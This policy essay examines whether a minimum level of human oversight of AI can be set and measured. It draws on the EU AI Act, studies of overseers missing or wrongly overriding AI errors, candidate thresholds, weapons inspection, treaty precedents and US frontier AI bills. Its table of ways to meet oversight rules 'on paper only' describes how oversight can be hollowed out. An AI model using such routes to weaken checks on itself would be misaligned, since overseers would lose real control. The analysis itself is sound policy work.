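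National authorities can offer advice in the meantime. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published a guideline on human oversight in December 2025, but it contains only recommendations.

### Is there an enforceable minimum?

Flexible wording is practical because the same article covers credit scores, medical devices and border control. A rule that required two minutes of human attention per decision might be too weak for a cancer diagnosis and unworkable for a system that stops a machine when a worker's hand gets too close. Words like "commensurate" let lawmakers set a single standard without listing every use.

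They may also have made agreement easier. The Council adopted its 2022 position unanimously, although a weighted majority would have been enough. In November 2023, the presidency listed twelve political disputes for the last round of talks, and only one, about exceptions for the police, directly involved Article 14. Governments and Parliament seem to have settled the rest of the article at a technical level.

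This evidence is weaker than it looks. France proposed removing the word "fully" almost two years before the final deal, so the change was not a last-minute concession to save the Act. The published versions also contain no precise alternative, such as a minimum time per decision, that governments considered and rejected. Flexible wording may have prevented a dispute, or there may have been little demand for anything stricter.

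The opposing case is that an authority will struggle to prove a breach. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers turning Article 14 into a checklist. That would make compliance easy to verify, but a company could tick every box without reducing the risks. The list could also never be complete, since one could always add another requirement, such as a particular skill for overseers or a maximum shift length. Providers of recruitment software carry out their own conformity assessments, so usually no outside body will examine their choices about oversight before the product goes on sale.

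The Act does contain some enforceable minimum. Once the rules apply, an authority could act against a program that makes its rejections irreversible or a manager who forbids a recruiter to overrule the program. For a large company, fines for such breaches can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Courts can also make the Act's vague words more precise over time, as they did with European competition law. The CCW's September report provides no comparable enforcement.

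But the critics are right about the recruiter with 14 seconds per application. She has every formal power that Article 14 requires but almost no chance to use it. An employer who wants to save money is more likely to overload an overseer than to disable the stop button, so the Act is least clear about one of the most likely failures.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus delayed those demands without fixing them. A vague rule can be both too strict and too weak. A cautious company may pay for more supervision than any court would require, while a less cautious one treats a recruiter's hurried glance as enough and waits for an authority to object.

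## Can a minimum level of human oversight be measured?

A minimum standard needs a test that an outsider can apply. If only the company or army concerned can judge whether its oversight was good enough, nobody else can prove a breach, and the minimum is in practice only an aspiration. For example, the AI Act gives an inspector no figure to compare with the work log of the recruiter who has 14 seconds per job application.

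An inspector can test the design of a system, the process around it or the results. A design requirement might be a working stop button. A process requirement might be that a trained person reviews every output, which the inspector can check against certificates and logs. A results requirement might be that reviewers catch at least 60 per cent of the system's errors. People ultimately want results from oversight, but results are the hardest to check because the inspector has to know which outputs were wrong.

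*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a results standard. It also lists preconditions for oversight: overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and they need the authority, skill and time to act. Design and process requirements are mostly meant to secure these preconditions. Whether such requirements make a good minimum standard depends on how often overseers with the training and power to intervene catch errors in practice.

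### What trained reviewers miss

The first version of Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) surveyed 40 policies that told people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that all of the policies assumed people could do this, but that the evidence he reviewed suggested people could not. Later experiments support his view that overseers miss errors, but they also show that overseers vary widely and that many reject good outputs.

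Training does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases each. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. Both groups would have complied with a rule that a trained person must review each case.

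Experience helps more, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, which is probably a higher error rate than a hospital would accept from a real product.

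Reviewers are also poor judges of their own work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 remaining cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. A signed statement that someone carefully reviewed an output is therefore weak evidence that the output is correct.

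Small obstacles also affect oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. An employer could therefore weaken oversight without changing anyone's authority, for example by requiring a written explanation for each override but not for each approval.

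The military evidence is thinner and somewhat more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a study in which 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. The cadets then received advice and could change their answers. On the easier tasks, they switched to a wrong answer on an AI system's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for young, university-educated members of the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the paper's statistical model estimates rates of about 8 and 18 per cent. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study could not establish this, and a survey is weak evidence of how officers would behave under fire.

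### Overseers who reject good advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan. A third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

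The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory model equally often. Without advice they had favoured women, but with the discriminatory model they discriminated against women and Italians. Even when a model strongly recommended one applicant, though, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the main problem algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject automated advice, rather than automation bias. Some participants overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences.

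All these professionals had the authority to override, and many used it. An inspector who looked only at that authority and the override logs would have seen active oversight. The discrimination appears only when someone compares the choices across groups of applicants. Experts and policymakers who discussed the findings wanted regulators to assess outcomes rather than just compliance with rules. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, also calls for continuous monitoring of outcomes and clearer guidance on when to override.

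American bail judges, who can override an algorithm's recommendation about whom to release before trial, differ in how well they oversee it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 per cent did better, in both accuracy and fairness, and seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Both groups would meet a minimum that requires only that a judge make the decision.

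### When oversight adds errors

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. An overseer with the legal power to override them does so 68 times, correcting 30 of the wrong outputs but also overriding 38 of the 950 correct ones. With 20 missed errors and 38 new ones, the total rises from 50 to 58.

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the overseer spoils. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

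ec > (1 − e)f.

In the illustration, ec is 0.03 and (1 − e)f is 0.038. The overseer spoils 4 per cent of the correct outputs, but could spoil at most about 3.2 per cent and still break even. If the system improved until only 10 outputs in 1,000 were wrong, and the overseer still caught 60 per cent of them, that limit would fall to about 0.6 per cent. A floor that specifies only a catch rate therefore becomes a worse guide as systems improve. An overseer could also meet any such floor by rejecting everything.

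*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its sources in front of them. With the AI system's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, so their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They did better than they had alone, but the published counts imply that the AI system's own answers were right 87.5 per cent of the time. If the physicians had been there to oversee the system, they would have raised the number of wrong answers from 92 to 128 out of 736.

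A requirement based on results has to specify what it compares the overseer with. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials from 2024 to 2026 in which doctors who used AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone. These comparisons probably understate what doctors contribute in a clinic, where they can examine a patient and notice things that nobody has typed into the system.

Chanda and colleagues' results also give a reason to doubt that an AI system should always show its evidence. In cases where the physician was right at first and the system was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer 23 out of 25 times when they saw no support for the system's answer in the cited sources, but only 8 out of 23 times when they thought a source supported it. Requiring citations could therefore help overseers in most cases but mislead them when the system is wrong, which is when their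 oversight matters most.

Errors also differ in severity, so counting them is not enough to show whether oversight helped. Suppose each of the system's original errors in the illustration does w times as much harm as a wrongful override. Oversight then changes the total harm from 50w to 20w + 38, which is an improvement if w is above about 1.27. If the system screens scans for cancer, a missed tumour is usually much worse than an unnecessary follow-up test, so oversight reduces the total harm even though it increases the number of errors. In other settings, a wrongful override does the greater harm. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

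Errors in oversight can also become more severe without becoming more frequent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI help. The experts replaced a good estimate of their own with a bad one from the AI about 7 per cent of the time. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

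Setting a minimum level of oversight requires deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes that choice explicit, although its overseers were AI models rather than people. When these models received a detailed record of how the work was done, the share of flawed work they missed fell from 1.4 per cent to zero, but the share of good work they rejected rose from 39 to 60 per cent. With equal amounts of good and flawed work, the detailed record is worth using only if a missed error is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Regulators could set such a ratio for credit scoring or medical scans, but rival armies seem unlikely to agree on one for air strikes.

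### Four candidate thresholds

The figures below are illustrations. A party could meet any of these minimums on paper without improving its oversight.

| Minimum | What an inspector would check | How to meet it on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| Two minutes per decision | Time stamps | Leave each case open while doing something else |
| Overseers catch 60 per cent of planted errors | Results of a test that hides known errors among ordinary work | Plant obvious errors, warn the overseers or tell them to reject everything |
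| Overseers have authority to stop the system | Written powers and a working stop function | Punish anyone who uses it |
| A weapon searches at most 10 square kilometres for 20 minutes | Software settings and mission records | Start a new mission automatically every 20 minutes |

**Time per decision** is the easiest measure to record. In the programming experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But some of the extra time probably went into repairing the defect after finding it, so making everyone stay for ten minutes would not produce the same success rate. An inspector would also struggle to tell reading from idleness. People who resolved the defect spent 62 per cent of the time not typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it, so an employer that used keyboard activity to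 prove attention might reward the less careful reviewers. Mouse movements did not distinguish the two groups.

A minimum time still rules out the worst cases. Nobody can read a two-page application properly in 14 seconds, whatever the recruiter's skill.

**Planted errors** measure performance more directly, but the result depends heavily on who chooses them. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved 75 per cent of the hidden defects in one task and 8 per cent in another. A company that wrote its own test would have a strong incentive to use the easier kind. People may also be more alert during a test. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that an inspector should spread planted errors thinly through normal work and not announce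 them.

Spreading planted errors thinly makes the test slow, because a reliable result requires many of them. If the pass mark is 60 per cent and the test has 20 planted errors, an overseer who catches only half of errors on average will pass about one time in four. With 100 planted errors, that overseer will pass about 3 per cent of the time. A large recruitment firm could run a test of that size in a few weeks, but a military unit that approves a few strikes a month would need simulated exercises. In either case, the inspector should also count wrongful overrides, or people who reject everything will pass.

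Authority to stop a system is necessary, but people who have it may not use it. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals put their employers' interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. An inspector could ask how often staff had used the stop function, but "never" might mean either that they were afraid to use it or that the system had worked well. Planting a failure serious enough to require a stop would help show which was true.

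Limits on area and duration work even if the operator falls asleep, since a weapon with a 20-minute limit still stops searching after 20 minutes. Such limits reduce the damage that poor oversight can do, but they are not evidence that the oversight is good. To prevent automatic restarts, the rule would have to require a new human decision before each mission, and an inspector would then have to check how carefully someone made that decision.

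Another option is to set the reliability that a system and its overseers must reach together, and calculate how much human review this takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. A single review quota would have been too low for one system or unnecessarily high for the other. The calculation depends on an assumption about how many errors reviewers catch, which would need to be tested by planting errors in the work they review.

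### Inspecting a product and inspecting a weapon

In a product market, authorities can get evidence in several ways. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them must normally keep the logs for at least six months. Authorities can also demand documents and test the product themselves. Rejected applicants, employees and competitors can complain, which gives authorities information that the company did not choose to supply.

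Inspectors can also use the template that Gaube and colleagues designed for auditors and regulators, among others. It records who monitors a system, what information they receive and when they should intervene. When the researchers tried it on a hiring system, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. The company could have truthfully reported two overseers without revealing this risk. But even complete records mostly show who clicked and when, so an authority concerned with results would have to order planted-error tests or compare the system's decisions with what happened afterwards.

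Weapons are much harder to inspect. An army has a good reason to keep its targeting software secret, since an enemy who knew how the software recognised a tank could disguise one. The software can also change after an inspection. A drone that waits for approval when inspected on Monday might attack without approval after an update on Tuesday, and it would look the same from outside.

Even after a war has begun, outsiders may be unable to establish basic facts. Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on strikes against people whom the Lavender software had identified in Gaza. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably incorrect and that the targeting errors had more to do with the confidence levels commanders accepted. If a treaty had set a minimum time per target, this disagreement would have become a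 dispute over a breach, and the accused state would have held the evidence.

States could reduce the problem by having their armies publish a short cryptographic fingerprint of the log after each strike, while keeping the log itself secret. If another state later challenged the strike, the army could show the log to an agreed investigator, who would check that it still matched the fingerprint. This would expose later tampering, but not a log that was false from the start or a strike that the army never recorded. The army would also still have to agree to show the log.

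Physical limits are easier to verify than software limits. A weapon with ten minutes of fuel cannot search for targets for three weeks, whatever its software allows. Foreign analysts already estimate range and endurance from tests, wreckage and photographs. Such limits would suit short-range weapons best, because armies also want long-range drones for reconnaissance. A software update could let a reconnaissance drone that carries missiles choose its own targets.

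### Can a number suit every context?

Opponents of numerical minimums argue that oversight varies too much between settings. The programming experiment supports this argument, since the same people using the same tools did very well on some tasks and very badly on others. Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems in which many AI agents interact, so a minimum time per decision would have little meaning there. A number that suited every setting would have to be so low that it changed almost nothing. For example, a minimum of two seconds per decision might be tolerable for a ship's missile defences, but it would also make the recruiter's 14 seconds per decision legal.

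A contextual rule can still contain fixed limits. Drivers must adjust their speed to the weather and stay below the posted limit even on a clear day. An oversight rule could similarly require review that suits the context and set a minimum for each type of use. For recruitment, it might set a minimum review time for rejecting an applicant and require an outside body to choose the planted errors. For weapons, it might require a new human decision at least every 24 hours. A ship's crew could reauthorize its defensive system once a day without much trouble, but an army could no longer launch a drone and leave it to search for targets for three weeks.

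A fixed minimum can also lead parties to do less than they otherwise would. In the coalition experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, most contributions exactly matched the agreed minimum. Similarly, a company that now gives recruiters five minutes per application might cut this to two if two became the legal minimum. Keeping the general duty alongside the number offers some protection, because an authority could still argue that two minutes was too little for a complicated application. It would have to prove this without relying on the number, as it must now.

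## Do agreed minimums rise later or block stricter rules?

A minimum that changes little today may still be worth accepting if the parties raise it later. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch were counting on this in 2026 when they asked delegates in Geneva to adopt the July draft and leave stronger rules for treaty negotiations. But governments could settle for a weak rule, which might even forbid the stricter rules some of them want.

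### How the ozone limits tightened

The best-known example of an agreed minimum that later rose is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its first version required industrialised countries to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. Within five years the parties had agreed to give up CFCs almost entirely.

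| Agreement | Limits on the main CFCs in industrialised countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | No increase from 1989, a 20 per cent cut from 1993 and a 50 per cent cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | A 50 per cent cut by 1995, 85 per cent by 1997 and a phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | A 75 per cent cut by 1994 and a phase-out by 1996 |

Developing countries had more time, and had to phase out CFCs by 2010.

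Substitutes made the later cuts affordable. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In March 1988, shortly after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The 1987 limits probably made later limits cheaper to meet, because they gave companies a reason to invest in replacements.

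The treaty also gave countries financial reasons to join. From 1990, members had to ban CFC imports from non-members, so a country outside the treaty could not profit by selling CFCs to members that were limiting their own production. From the same year, a fund paid developing countries' extra costs of complying, and China and India joined within two years.

Two procedures kept the limits under discussion. Experts had to reassess the science at least every four years. If consensus failed, the parties could tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, originally only if that majority accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. The decision bound every party, including any that had voted against it. The parties have always agreed on these adjustments without a vote, but a reluctant government knew that the others could outvote it. Adding a new chemical was harder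 because it took a formal amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it.

### What human oversight lacks

Human oversight has no close equivalent of a new coolant. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, but a weapon that waits for a person's approval is slower, and speed may be why an army wanted an autonomous one. Better tools are more likely to help with civilian oversight. Software that picked out the most doubtful rejections could help the recruiter use her time well, and a higher minimum would then cost her employer less. Without such tools, the employer mostly has to pay for more hours of work.

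The AI Act does have something like the trade measures, since foreign companies must meet its requirements to sell in the EU. A protocol on autonomous weapons could also restrict sales to states that don't join, but the states with the most advanced weapons build their own.

The UN set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its mandate excludes military uses. No one has a measure of oversight as clear as the thickness of the ozone layer, so a scientific review could not easily show that the present minimum is failing.

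The CCW differs most from the Montreal Protocol in its adjustment procedure. CCW parties amend a protocol by consensus, and the amendment binds only the states that accept it. They have raised a minimum this way once, in 1996, when they strengthened the 1980 protocol on mines. The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons has never changed, although several governments have asked to revisit it.

The Montreal Protocol was also unusually successful, so it is a poor guide to the average treaty. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set modest emission limits for 2008 to 2012, and its supporters expected tighter ones to follow. Canada withdrew before the second period began, while Japan and Russia stayed in but refused new targets. The amendment setting the new limits took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

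A minimum seems to rise when complying with it makes the next step easier and no single party can block that step. Neither condition currently holds for autonomous weapons. A government that accepts a weak protocol in Geneva because it expects a stronger one later should therefore have some other reason to think the objectors will change their minds.

### From declaration to covenant

Supporters of non-binding texts similarly promise that an ideal will become law over time. Their usual example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted as "a common standard of achievement" in December 1948, by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions. Two binding covenants built on it, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. They were adopted in 1966 and took effect in 1976. If the expert group produced a declaration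 in 2028 and it led to binding rules on autonomous weapons at the same pace, those rules would take effect in 2056.

Much of the delay came from disagreement between Western governments and the Soviet bloc over which rights mattered most. In 1952 the General Assembly decided to write two treaties instead of one, which let governments choose between them. The United States joined the covenant on civil and political rights in 1992 but has only signed the one on economic, social and cultural rights. China joined the economic covenant in 2001 but has not ratified the civil and political one. More than 170 states have joined each covenant, but the two most powerful countries have each joined only one. Neither covenant includes the Declaration's rights to own property and to seek asylum, so part of the ideal was also lost.

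The Declaration had influence long before 1976. Drafters of many new constitutions borrowed from it, and courts treat some of its content, such as the ban on torture, as customary law that binds every state. A text on human oversight could similarly affect military manuals before any treaty exists.

Other declarations have led to binding treaties much faster. The General Assembly adopted a declaration against racial discrimination in 1963 and a binding convention in 1965, when many newly independent members were pressing for one. It adopted a declaration against torture in 1975 and a convention in 1984. Political demand seems to explain the pace better than the declarations' wording does. Most CCW parties already want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but demand is lacking in Russia and the United States, and a declaration would do little to increase it there.

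### When the law forbids going further

A rule can let companies do more than the minimum it sets but bar national or state parliaments from requiring them to.

EU lawyers distinguish minimum harmonisation, which lets member states set stricter rules, from full harmonisation, which does not. The EU's working time directive, an example of minimum harmonisation, guarantees at least four weeks of paid leave, and a member state can give its workers six. The directive on unfair commercial practices is an example of full harmonisation. Belgium used to ban most offers that tied one product to another, and a competitor invoked this ban against the oil company Total, which gave drivers free breakdown cover when they bought fuel. In 2009 the Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not keep its general ban, because the directive did not contain one and left no room for stricter national rules.

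The AI Act is closer to full harmonisation. The first recital in its preamble rules out national restrictions on developing, marketing and using AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them. Article 14 contains no such authorisation, so a member state probably cannot make the developer of the hiring program build in more oversight than the Act requires. The EU treaties allow stricter national rules on a few narrow grounds, including protection of the working environment, but the state must notify the Commission, which can reject the rules.

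Member states have more freedom over the retailer that uses the program. They can pass laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and the Act leaves in place deployers' other duties under national law. So a national law could probably require a manager to spend at least ten minutes on any dismissal that software recommends. It is less certain that a state could set a minimum time for a manager to spend on rejecting an applicant, because applicants are not yet the retailer's workers. The Court of Justice may have to decide.

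The Act also lets member states restrict remote biometric identification more tightly or drop the two-person check for their police, so the common minimum on this point only loosely limits how strict or lenient their rules can be.

### Two kinds of preemption

In the United States, this is a question of preemption, where federal law displaces state law. Suppose three states have different rules on how long a recruiter must spend on an application before rejecting it, and Congress then sets a federal minimum of one minute. Congress could displace only the state rules that require less than a minute, or it could also displace those that require more.

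| State rule before | If Congress displaces only weaker rules | If Congress displaces stricter rules too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 180 seconds | 180 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Average | 100 seconds | 60 seconds |

The average before the federal law was 70 seconds. If Congress overrides the stricter rule, applicants in two of the three states are better protected, but the average falls.

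The federal minimum wage overrides weaker state rules but allows stricter ones. It has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and most states now require more, but workers in the others are still waiting for Congress to raise it. The federal law on medical devices overrides stricter rules too, because it forbids state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In 2008 the Supreme Court relied on those words to reject state-law claims against the maker of a catheter that had burst inside a patient, since federal regulators had approved the device.

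### The frontier AI bills

The American proposals of 2026 cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and mostly bind the companies that develop them. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan had already faced significant pushback over this provision.

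The sponsors narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of consultation, according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases, and introduced the reworked bill in July as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). The text, published by the Office of Lori Trahan, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. States could still have regulated employers and others who use AI, protected children and set rules for their own agencies. But the narrower preemption had no end date, whereas the June version would have expired.

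The word "new" left some doubt about whether the clause applied to existing state laws. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) removes most of that doubt by naming the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets.

Under the July text, a state could have required the retailer's recruiter to spend two minutes on each rejection, because that rule would bind a user of AI. A duty on developers would have been harder to enforce. For example, a state might have been able to require a person to approve every experiment that an AI company's research agents run, because that duty is not obviously a matter of disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. But if the duty's purpose was to prevent catastrophes, the state could not have required an outside audit to check that the company obeyed it.

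The July bill would also have limited the federal government. The Secretary of Commerce could have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. No other federal official, including the president, could have restricted a model on that ground by any other route. According to the summary, an official could have raised the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a company under the law. Raising them could have exempted companies without a vote in Congress.

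By December, none of the three main bills displaced stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

| Proposal | Main federal requirement | Stricter state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Published safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | Displaced in three areas | Referred to House committees in July |
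| FRONTIER Act, revised | Outside evaluations, but no binding safety standards | Kept | Trahan's bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Kept | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards set by the government, with its own evaluators inside companies | Kept | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |

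The July version is H.R. 9925 in the official record, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) tracks. Targeted News Service carried Democratic senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act, which he sponsors. None of these proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Only the SAFE AI Act draft deals directly with the level of human oversight. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". It could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and the two powers together would let it ban fully automated AI research. Because Congress would leave the level of oversight to the agency, the agency could raise it without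 new legislation, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened their limits, but a later administration could also lower it. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, and today's wording may be outdated by then.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the bill much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. He also fears that a weak law would delay a stronger one, because it could use up Congress's unusual willingness to act on AI. Governments that rejected the weaker cluster munitions protocol in 2011 had a related fear that it would legitimise what they had already banned.

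Preemption had been part of the bargain between the two parties in the House. According to the legal think tank LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill that displaced state laws before he persuaded Trahan. Her revised version drops preemption, and he has not formally signed on to it, though the two are still talking. But Republican support does not always depend on preemption. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, praised that bill for leaving room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

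### One rule or fifty

In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan argue for a single, clear national framework that protects Americans, supports innovation and keeps the United States in the lead. Protecting Americans is a good reason for a national minimum, since an unsafe model in Texas can harm people in Ohio. But it does not by itself justify overriding a stricter California law, which would protect people in Ohio too.

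Industry's stronger argument is that complying with many laws at once is costly. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports the view that consistent national standards would reduce fragmentation and support innovation. The cost depends on how the state laws differ. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours can meet both deadlines. Requiring separate audits by auditors licensed in each state would be much more wasteful. If one state required a company to keep its oversight logs for a year and another required it to delete them after a month, the company could not obey both.

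There is also a democratic objection to state rules. A company usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can in practice decide what everyone else gets, even though voters in Texas, for example, have no say in California's legislature. Supporters of preemption can reasonably argue that only Congress represents voters in every state, though that argument is less persuasive while Congress has no law of its own.

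The case for letting states go further rests largely on speed and trust. California, New York and Illinois legislated on frontier AI while Congress was still discussing drafts. In September a coalition including the consumer group Public Citizen and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for "a strong floor" that states could exceed, and warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. It called its demands, which included mandatory safety standards and independent audits, the minimum threshold for any federal law.

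The two sides could settle much of this by standardizing incident reports and letting states set different minimums for oversight. A single federal form and deadline for the reports would remove duplicated paperwork with little loss of public safety. Oversight minimums can vary because a company can meet them all by meeting the highest. One state can require a person to approve more of an AI company's experiments without preventing another state from requiring less.

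### Clauses that keep a minimum open

The simplest way for drafters to help keep a minimum from becoming fixed is to include a clause that explicitly permits stricter rules. The Montreal Protocol allows parties to take "more stringent measures", and the 1966 human rights covenants forbid a state to use them as a pretext for cutting back rights that it already protects more fully. The sponsors' press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026), calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". A press release does not bind anyone, so a court will care more about whether the final bill contains equivalent words.

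A review date forces officials to reconsider a minimum requirement but not to raise it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required a yearly review of its minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. The responsible official would have made updates where they thought them necessary, so an official who preferred the existing requirements could have held the review without changing them.

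Non-regression clauses are promises not to lower existing standards. In their 2020 trade agreement, the EU and Britain each promised not to weaken their labour protections in ways that affect trade or investment between them. Such a promise works better in a treaty than in a statute, because a legislature can repeal its own promise. In 2026, for example, EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules without needing anyone else's consent.

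A scheduled increase is stronger than any of these. Under the original Montreal Protocol, the 50 per cent cut in CFCs would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise, so its supporters did not have to win another vote. A protocol on autonomous weapons could require a new human decision every 24 hours at first and every 12 hours from 2032, unless the parties agreed by consensus to keep the longer limit. Any party that supported the stricter limit could then block an attempt to cancel it. Russia and the United States would see this too, and would probably fight over the 12-hour limit as hard as the 24-hour one.
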